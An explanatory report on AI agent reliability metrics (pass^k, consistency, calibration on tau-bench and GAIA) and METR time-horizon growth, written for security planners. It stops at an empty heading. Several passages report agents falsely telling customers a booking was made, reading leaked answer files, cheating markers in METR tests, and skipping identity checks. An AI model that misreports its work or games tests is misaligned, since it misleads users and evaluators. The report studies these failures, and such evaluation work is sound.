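# The reliability of AI agents and planning security for capability growth

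## What does it mean for an AI agent to be reliable?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and gather research. Agents fail too often for people to leave many tasks to them, but the tasks they can complete have quickly become longer and harder. Both facts matter to anyone protecting a computer network, because a defence can take months or years to build and the agents will have changed by then. A security planner therefore has to choose whether to plan for today's agents or for those she expects when the plan takes effect.

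### An agent changes a flight

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on requests such as an airline passenger asking to fly to a different city, with a second language model playing the customer. The agent has a policy document and a set of tools, small programs that look up a reservation, search for flights or change the database. The model itself only produces text. Other software, called a scaffold or harness, gives the model the passenger's message and the policy, detects when its output is a request to run a tool, runs the tool and returns the result to the model for the next step.

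Anthropic's testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent" to mean the model and the scaffold working together. By this definition, the same model with different tools, or with a different rule for retrying after an error, is a different agent and may fail at different points.

In one τ-bench case, the passenger has a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids changing. The agent has to refuse the change and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. The database software enforces some rules. For example, it returns an error if the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the passenger's profile. But the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for, based on the baggage allowance for the passenger's membership status and cabin class. If it gets the number wrong, the software still accepts the charge.

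An agent can tell a customer "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation, so testers inspect the database. Yao and colleagues compare the database's final state with the only outcome that the request and the policy allow, and check that the agent's replies contained the information the customer needed. They concede that an agent can pass this test and still break the rules, for example by making the right change without first asking the customer to confirm it.

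### Capability and reliability

An agent's capability is what it can do at least some of the time. Its reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it does those things, and how limited the harm is when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures these four parts separately because an average success rate reveals little about any of them.

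Suppose the airline tries two agents, and each succeeds on 80% of runs. The steady agent always handles four-fifths of the kinds of request correctly and always fails on the remaining fifth, say bookings that combine several payment methods. The erratic agent can handle every kind of request, but has a one-in-five chance of failing on any given run.

After a few weeks of trials, the airline knows which requests the steady agent fails on. It can send those to its staff, give the agent everything else, and ask its engineers to look into the payment problem. It can do none of this with the erratic agent, because any request could be the next to fail. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about two models of equal accuracy, arguing that targeted repair and safe use behind guardrails are possible only when the set of failures is fixed. By the definitions above, the steady agent is more reliable,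 although the erratic agent has the wider capability because it completes every kind of request some of the time.

Two measures make the difference visible. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent has a chance p of completing a task, and its attempts are independent of each other, then for that task:

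- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

The score on a set of tasks is the average of the scores on each task. Researchers who test code-writing models commonly use pass@k, because an automatic test can pick out the one program that works. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer with the same request should get the same correct treatment. The two airline agents score as follows.

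| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80% | 80% |
| pass@3 | 80% | 99.2% |
| pass^3 | 80% | 51.2% |
| pass@8 | 80% | 99.9997% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 16.8% |

Repeating the tasks pushes the erratic agent's two scores towards opposite ends of the scale but leaves the steady agent's scores unchanged. The table also shows why a tester can't calculate pass^k from an average success rate alone and has to run each task several times. Raising 0.8 to the eighth power gives 16.8%, which is correct for the erratic agent, but the steady agent's pass^8 is still 80%.

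Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from such runs by taking every possible group of k runs and calculating the share of groups in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds on four of five runs, the runs form ten possible pairs. Both runs succeeded in six of those pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%.

The formulas assume that attempts succeed or fail independently. In τ-bench, every attempt starts from the same database and instruction, and attempts differ only through random variation in the models' text. In ordinary use, attempts can share a cause of failure. If the airline forgets to update its policy document, ten attempts at the same refund will probably all fail, and a calculation from the average success rate then overestimates pass@k and underestimates pass^k.

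Pass^k also does not measure how severe a failure is. An agent that occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder can have the same pass^k as one that occasionally deletes it.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a given length of time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet carry over to agents, because nobody has settled what its terms mean for them. It is unclear, for example, whether an agent has failed if it changes the right flight but skips the identity check. Nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and instructions an agent will meet, and the software and data around it keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues offer their own measures as a working substitute until the field has something stricter. For now, a reliability figure for an agent holds for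 the tasks, scaffold and conditions of the test that produced it, and a buyer with other tasks should be wary of it.

### The time horizon

Another way to express an agent's capability is by the length of the tasks it can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a curve fitted to its test results gives it a 50% chance of success. Its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve gives it an 80% chance.

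A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long a person would need for it. The agent may finish much sooner. METR (2026) warns against concluding that people can hand over every task shorter than two hours, and notes that some tasks, where errors matter and are hard to check, need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile.

The horizon also does not show whether an agent performs consistently on a given task. An agent that always completes half of all two-hour tasks and always fails the rest would have the same horizon as one that completes every two-hour task half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon's meaning as "somewhere in between" these two cases.

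### Augmentation and automation

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its output before it takes effect. With this check, the use is called augmentation, and without it, automation. When a member of staff reads and approves a change that the airline's agent has drafted, the airline is using the agent for augmentation. If the agent writes straight to the reservation database, that is automation, even though the model, the scaffold and the success rate are the same.

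Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The difference is that a reviewer can catch the assistant's errors, but only if she can spot them, and a baggage charge that is off by one bag looks much like a correct one. If she approves drafts without reading them, the airline is in effect running the agent autonomously, even though no one decided to.

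In *New Paper*, a blog post about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan judge that automating high-stakes work requires three to five "nines" of reliability, meaning a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%. If an airline handled 10,000 requests a day, an agent with an 80% success rate would get 2,000 of them wrong. An agent with three nines would get ten wrong a day, and one with five nines would get about one wrong every ten days.

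### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about agents and security turn on three claims:

1. Agents are too unreliable for many tasks today.
2. The capability of agents is growing quickly.
3. Security planners should prepare for the capability they expect, not for the capability agents have now.

The first two claims are about agents, and researchers can test them by running agents on tasks. The two claims are compatible, and Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan hold both. They describe rapid gains in capability, and they expect unreliability to remain a barrier to deployment unless developers work on it directly. The third claim is about what people should do, so testing agents is not enough to settle it.

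A hospital's head of security may accept the first two claims completely. She would not let an agent near the patient records unsupervised, and she believes that agents will be able to do a good deal more in two years. She can still decline to spend this year's budget on defending against the attacks of two years from now, without contradicting anything she believes about agents. She may be able to put most of her defences in place within a week of the first warning, so she would lose little by waiting and could see which attacks actually arrive. Her staff may still reuse their passwords, and money for future threats would come out of the money to fix that. She may also think that the forecasts are right about the general direction but too vague for her to decide what to buy.

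To convince her of the third claim, someone would have to show that a particular defence takes longer to build than the time she will have once the threat appears. She would also need a forecast good enough for choosing the defence, and some reason to think that acting too early does less harm than acting too late. The answer could differ between defences in the same hospital, since she can change a firewall rule in an afternoon but replacing the patient-record system may take years.

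The third claim does not strictly depend on the second either. A planner who sees only a small chance that capability will keep growing quickly might still prepare for it if such growth would cause losses she could not absorb.

An agent that cannot be trusted to change a flight may still be worth defending against, depending on who runs it and who bears the consequences when it fails. The first claim is therefore not always an argument against the third, though people sometimes use it as one.

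### Two security problems

One problem for security planners is attackers who use agents, for instance to look for weaknesses in a company's network and break in. An attacker chooses the target and can often try again after a failure. If a failed attempt takes few resources and nobody notices it, the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

The other problem is agents that harm the organisation running them. The airline's agent can issue refunds and open passengers' records, so its mistakes can do damage, and an outsider may be able to steer it into making them. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that skips an identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so nobody is harmed. But anyone who guessed a booking reference could get past the check in the same way, so the lapse in reliability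 is also a security vulnerability.

In a notice in its official journal, the Federal Register (2026), the US government asked for public comment on the security of AI agents. It noted that organisations can deploy agents with little or no human oversight, and warned that security problems may make agents less reliable. Princeton CITP, a university technology-policy centre, replied with a submission whose first theme is "reliability failures as security threats". However, Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their reliability measurements, so a good score is no evidence that an agent can withstand someone trying to mislead it.

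The erratic agent shows how much the two problems can differ. Given eight attempts at a task, it almost always succeeds at least once, and one success may be enough for an attacker. It gets all eight right only about one time in six, so an airline that left it to handle eight passengers unsupervised would usually have to compensate at least one of them.

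## How unreliable are AI agents today?

In the most detailed tests so far, the best agents complete about four in five short tasks, and an agent that completes a task once may fail it on the next run. Newer agents finish fewer than half of longer professional jobs.

Most of the evidence on how agents fail comes from a paper by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, which appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. After circulating a preprint, they corrected an error in one of their main measures, repaired the tests and added newer models, so figures from the preprint are out of date.

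### How the Princeton group tested agents

The group tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first set of tasks was GAIA, 165 questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files and running code. A simple example is finding the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Each question has one short correct answer, and people typically get more than 90% right. The second set was the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test. The group used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the remaining 24.

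Those errors had made agents look much worse than they were. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an accuracy of 52.8% on the original 50 tasks and 71.8% on the 26 tasks without errors. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the group publishes its results, describes problems with GAIA too. Some made agents look better than they were, because agents could open a folder containing the correct answers and also found copies online. But missing software made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail. The group fixed these problems for the final version.

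The group measured reliability in four dimensions, using twelve measures in all:

- **Consistency.** They ran every task five times without changing anything and compared the results, the actions and the costs.
- **Robustness.** They compared an agent's normal success rate with its success rate under three kinds of disturbance. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each request in five ways, imitating the typos and abbreviations of a hurried person. Software made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2. Tools also returned their data under different names or in a different order.
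- **Predictability.** They asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, then compared the rating with the result.
- **Safety.** They had GPT-4o read the records of the runs and look for broken rules.

An agent had ten minutes for a GAIA task and five for a τ-bench task, so the results describe short pieces of work.

The table gives GAIA results for five of the agents. The Gemini figures come from the page for Google, and the GPT-5.5 figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. All scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

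| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to tool faults | Robustness to rewording | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
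| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

### Running the same task five times

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If p is the share of its runs that succeed, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². The figure in the table is the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has p = 0.8 and scores 0.36, while one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, as does one that fails all five, because both are fully consistent.

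The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p). The variance is zero when every run ends the same way and peaks at 0.25 when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

In the preprint, a task scored zero if the agent succeeded in four of five runs. The group had used a formula for estimating a whole population's variance from a small sample, which raises the variance by a quarter when there are five runs. That made it larger than the maximum the group was comparing it with, so the score came out negative and the software set it to zero. This happened to every task with mixed results, so the old score was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. In their blog post on the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues reported scores from 30% to 75%, which would mean the agents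 gave mixed results on 25% to 70% of tasks.

With the corrected formula, Princeton's scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks. They are higher because a task that an agent completes in four of five attempts no longer counts as a complete failure, not because the agents became more consistent.

The share of tasks with mixed results, meaning those an agent got right in some runs and wrong in others, can be estimated from its corrected score. With five runs, a mixed task scores either 0.36 or 0.04, and every other task scores 1. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.84 on GAIA, so between 17% and 25% of the questions had mixed results. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60, so its share was between 42% and 63%, or roughly half the questions.

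Outcome consistency needs to be read together with accuracy, because an agent that fails regularly can also score high. The least accurate agent on GAIA answers only 12.9% of questions correctly, yet its outcome consistency is 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

Running each task only five times also makes an agent look somewhat more consistent than it is. The erratic airline agent, which has an 80% chance of success on every request, would score 0.36 over a very large number of runs. With five runs per task, its expected score is about 0.49, because on some tasks all five runs agree by luck. The group chose to describe the runs it observed rather than estimate what more runs would show. That is reasonable, but it makes the published scores a little too high.

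The variation is surprising because the group removed much of the deliberate randomness. Language models usually pick each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The group set it to zero wherever a model allowed this. The remaining randomness comes from sources such as tiny rounding differences in the computers that run the model, which can change with the number of other users. The setting isn't available for models that reason at length before answering, so the group left those at their defaults. Rabanser and colleagues warn that some agents need a higher temperature to be most accurate, so they may be less consistent in ordinary use than in the tests.

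An agent may reach the same result through different steps each time. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.81 on GAIA for using the same mix of actions and 0.61 for using them in the same sequence. This variation matters to an auditor who has to establish what the agent normally does before it issues a refund, though not to a customer who gets the right flight.

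Costs also vary: on GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for steady use of resources, which corresponds to a typical spread of about half the average cost. A company running a few hundred tasks can absorb this variation, but it makes a single task hard to budget for. For most models, costs also become less predictable as questions get harder.

An agent's consistency depends heavily on the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its overall consistency, which combines results, actions and costs, as 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. A τ-bench agent has a short list of tools and a written policy, whereas a GAIA agent can visit any page on the web. Operators may therefore improve consistency more by narrowing an agent's task than by changing the model.

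### Reworded requests and broken tools

An agent's robustness score for a disturbance is its accuracy with the disturbance divided by its accuracy without it, capped at 1. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.88 on GAIA when the questions are reworded in the style of someone in a hurry, which means its accuracy drops from 79% to about 70%. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is a year older, drops from 47% to about 32%.

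For most of the leading models, rewording a request does less damage on τ-bench than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misread request can do only limited harm when few sequences of tool calls make sense. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake. Sensitivity to wording is a particular problem for a company whose customers write the requests, because a company whose own software writes them can keep to a wording that works.

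Some of the rewordings may have made the tasks easier. One of the paper's examples turns the Eiffel Tower question into a question about the population of Paris, which gives away part of the answer. If many rewordings did this, the scores would understate how sensitive agents are to a change of wording.

Broken tools seem to cause much less trouble. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when the test software injected timeouts, server errors and similar faults. Changing the names and order of the data also did little harm. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents can handle real technical failures but do worse when a sentence is rephrased.

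However, the faults may have been too mild to support that contrast. In the code printed in the paper's appendix, the software that injected a fault also retried the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three retries would fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiments ran as the code describes, only about 2% of tool calls ended in a failure the agent had to handle. The group notes that it tested only some of the disturbances agents meet in practice and left out changes such as a company moving its records to a new database structure.

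### Does the agent know when it is wrong?

If an agent's confidence were a good guide to its success, an airline could let it act alone when it was confident and send the other requests to staff. This would require calibration, meaning that the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. For example, it should complete 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. It would also require discrimination, meaning that the agent gives higher ratings to the tasks it gets right than to the ones it gets wrong. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings would score 0.5.

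Discrimination is more useful than calibration for deciding which requests to send to staff. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and gives each task a 70% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use its ratings to decide which tasks to check.

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Some of the improvement in other models may be due to higher accuracy, because an agent that reported 100% confidence on every task would have a calibration score equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a calibration score of 0.79 on GAIA, where its accuracy is 79.2%, and 0.81 on τ-bench, where its accuracy is 80.8%. It could have gotten both scores by reporting 100% confidence every time. GPT-5.5 scores 0.88 on GAIA, well above its accuracy of 62.8%, so its confidence ratings do carry information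 about its success rate.

Discrimination shows no such general progress. On GAIA, it fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, although accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points. On τ-bench, the group finds that discrimination has generally improved, but from a very low level. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* puts it at 0.57 for that model, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.52. These estimates are rough because they come from only 26 tasks, with few failures. Still, the group found that setting aside low-confidence answers would raise accuracy on τ-bench modestly for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 and hardly at all for most other models.

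The airline would therefore gain little by asking most of these agents which of their bookings to check. It would do better to sort requests by features that its own records link to failure, such as the use of several payment methods.

All these ratings came from asking the agent directly. Researchers can also train a second model to predict failures or inspect the probabilities inside the agent's own model. Rabanser and colleagues asked directly because companies that rent a model over the internet usually can't see inside it, and training a predictor requires labelled examples of successes and failures.

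### Broken rules

On τ-bench, the group looked for agents making unauthorised changes, getting amounts of money wrong, skipping identity checks and letting customers talk them out of following the airline's policy.

Newer models break these rules less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed them in 86% of conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 94% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 97%. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models. If an airline handled 10,000 conversations a day like those in the test, a model with a 97% rate would still break rules in 300 of them.

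Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but these labels deserve some caution. GPT-4o rated each error from 0 to 10, under instructions that classed exposed personal data and security problems as high severity, at 6 to 8. When the group calculated its harm score, it counted errors in that range as medium and gave them half the weight of the worst ones, though a security team would probably consider a leak of passenger records more than moderate.

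It is also unclear how many violations GPT-4o missed and how many it flagged by mistake. The group lists its reliance on a language model as a limitation and plans to have people check the results.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The group leaves out safety because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%. Across the two benchmarks, the overall score ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. A score of 0.87 does not mean that the agent works 87% of the time. One agent that completes only 27.6% of the tasks scores 0.76, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completes 52.8%, scores 0.73.

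Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice and weighting of measures is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments so that the results could not influence it. Their main finding, that reliability improved only slightly over two years of large gains in capability, depends on that choice. The individual findings depend on it less, because anyone can check, for example, whether an agent gives the same answer when it runs a GAIA question five times.

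### Other tests and longer jobs

The group used two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what people ask agents to do, and only one scaffold for each benchmark. It plans to test Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for their own models, and these might produce different results.

Repeated runs on office tasks also suggest that agents are unreliable. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, ran 18 models five times each on routine office tasks. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that the best model, GPT-5.5, completed 52% of the tasks on all five runs. It reached about 60% under Toloka's most generous scoring rule. Most models outside the leading group scored below 20%. Toloka has a commercial interest in showing that agents need more testing, so its figures are weaker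 evidence than the Princeton group's, but they cover different tasks and more models.

*Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests newer models on longer work, with 122 tasks that imitate professional work in 55 sub-industries. It comes from Snorkel AI, which also sells services to AI developers. The leading agent, which runs on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 56 tasks (45.9%). Agents running on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pass 53 and 52. Carbon's total runtime was 157 hours, or about 77 minutes per task if that covers one pass through the set. The Princeton group's agents had at most ten minutes per task.

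The average scores are 77.4% for Carbon, 71.6% for Opus 5.5 and 73.1% for Astra, much higher than the pass rates. The gap suggests that agents often do much of a task correctly without finishing it. If a pass earns full marks, Carbon averaged about 58% on the 66 tasks it failed.

How useful such a result is depends on who receives it. A specialist may find a half-finished analysis useful if she can quickly see what is missing. If the analysis looks complete but has a mistake somewhere in the middle, finding the mistake may take her nearly as long as doing the work herself. A client who receives the analysis directly may never find the mistake.

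We can learn little about consistency from the pass rates. Each one corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which is consistent with every agent having attempted each task only once. On a second run, Carbon might fail some of the 56 tasks it passed and pass some that it failed. The differences between the leading models are also too small to mean much, since Carbon passed only four more tasks than Astra.

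### What people can leave to an agent

None of these tests could show that an agent is ready for high-stakes work without supervision, even if it passed every run. When an agent passes n independent runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Five runs of each of the 26 τ-bench tasks make 130 runs, so a perfect result would be compatible with a failure on one request in 43. Repeating the same tasks is also less informative than trying 130 different ones.

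To demonstrate three nines, an airline would need about 3,000 varied requests in a row without a failure. Five nines would take about 300,000. The airline can collect this evidence during ordinary work by having staff approve the agent's drafts, if they really check them. But when the supplier updates the model or the airline changes the instructions, the old results may no longer hold, and much of the counting has to start again.

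Many tasks don't require anything close to 99.9% reliability. People can already leave an agent to work alone when a program checks the result before anyone relies on it and a failed attempt does little harm. For example, an agent can convert files into a required format if software can compare the new files with the originals. When a conversion fails the check, the agent can try again, so inconsistency mainly wastes time and computing. But the check has to cover what matters, and the agent must not be able to do damage while it works.

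Agents can also be useful working on their own where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as sorting incoming messages into folders, as long as they can't delete the messages.

The airline could let an agent answer questions about departure times from its live schedule once repeated trials had shown that it handled customers' different wordings. It could also let the agent prepare booking changes. Refunds are riskier, since wrong amounts were the most common violation in the tests. For now, staff should approve refunds, booking changes and access to other people's records.

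The case for review is at least as strong for long professional tasks. An agent that passes 46% of them can save a specialist a lot of work, but she should still check the result before sending it to a client.

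## How fast is the capability of AI agents growing?

The length of software tasks that the best agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months according to more recent estimates. These figures come mainly from METR. By spring 2026, the best agents had become too capable for METR's longest tasks. Data from inside AI companies suggests that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests, although the tasks they manage in real work are getting longer too.

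### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. If nobody has completed the task under timed conditions, a researcher usually estimates its length.

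The agent then attempts each task several times (six in METR's current procedure), and a program marks each attempt as a pass or fail. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the marking program instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. In the notation of METR (2026), the chance of success on a task of length t is

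p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The parameter β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The software finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If its β is 0.6, its 80% horizon is only 71 minutes, compared with three hours if its β is 1. With a β of 0.6, the curve is also shallow for tasks longer than 12 hours, so the agent would still complete 40% of tasks that take a person 24 hours.

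An agent's results near its 50% horizon are consistent on some tasks and vary between attempts on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The first five rows of the table come from the January 2026 release of METR's current test, which has 228 tasks, up from 170 (METR, 2026). The ranges are confidence intervals, which METR calculates by randomly resampling its tasks and results many times and refitting the curve each time.

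| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | not listed here |
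| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

In March 2026, after publishing the first five figures, METR corrected a mistake in its software. The software had been penalising steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow and the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, so Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could be closer to four and a quarter hours. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

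The mistake had the opposite effect on 80% horizons, generally making them too low. Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as showing that the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

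### Why the doubling time depends on the starting date

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. The line's slope gives the doubling time, which depends on the release date at which the line starts.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
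| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 290 times |
| Later readings | about 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |

The choice of growth rate matters a great deal over the life of a security plan. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would grow in two years to about a month of full-time human work at the slowest rate in the table, and to well over a year of work at the fastest.

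A trend line that starts in 2019 averages the slow early years with the faster recent ones. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time on METR's older task set at roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If growth has sped up, the long-run figure is out of date. But a line that starts in 2024 rests on fewer models, so one unusual result can change its slope. METR published confidence intervals for its longer trends but not for the 89-day figure.

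The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because older models had shorter horizons on the new set and newer models had longer ones. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR considers the new set better but says it probably measures a slightly different trend.

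Part of the apparent speed-up may come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore take an agent from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but going from 30 minutes to five hours requires much more improvement.

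This matters for the 89-day figure because the leading models passed through the flat stretch around 2024. METR estimated a horizon of about six minutes for GPT-4o, from May 2024, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the following February. But growth stayed fast afterwards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, almost a year later, the horizon grew from one hour to 12, doubling about every 97 days. On only the tasks that METR has kept private, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes, and the doubling time over the same period is about four months.

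Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a November summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, also gives a figure of four months. This is probably the best single estimate for recent growth on this kind of task, though the evidence fits anything from three to five months.

Nobody knows how long this pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, attributes the fast growth to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget and developers can no longer increase that share so quickly.

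### The tests are running out of hard tasks

To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. Its current set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. METR (2026) described the set as nearly saturated in a February progress report, and in May it added a warning to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Even the lengths of the long tasks are uncertain, because METR has timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the other 26. According to METR, about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. METR has also probably overestimated the lengths of some of the tasks that look longest, which would make the best agents look more capable than they are.

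When an agent is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, its results on easy tasks can noticeably change the estimate of its time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person a few minutes, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR replaced all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the curve became steeper. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

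Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. In June 2026, METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the agent cheated. At the top of the scale, a few extra passes can push the point where the curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the set. A security planner can conclude little from a range that wide, except that the agent is at or near the limit of the test.

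Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the doubling time less than the horizons. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every agent's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

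METR has started to rely on other kinds of test. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks relevant to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a fixed budget (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

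### The Epoch Capabilities Index and cyber horizons

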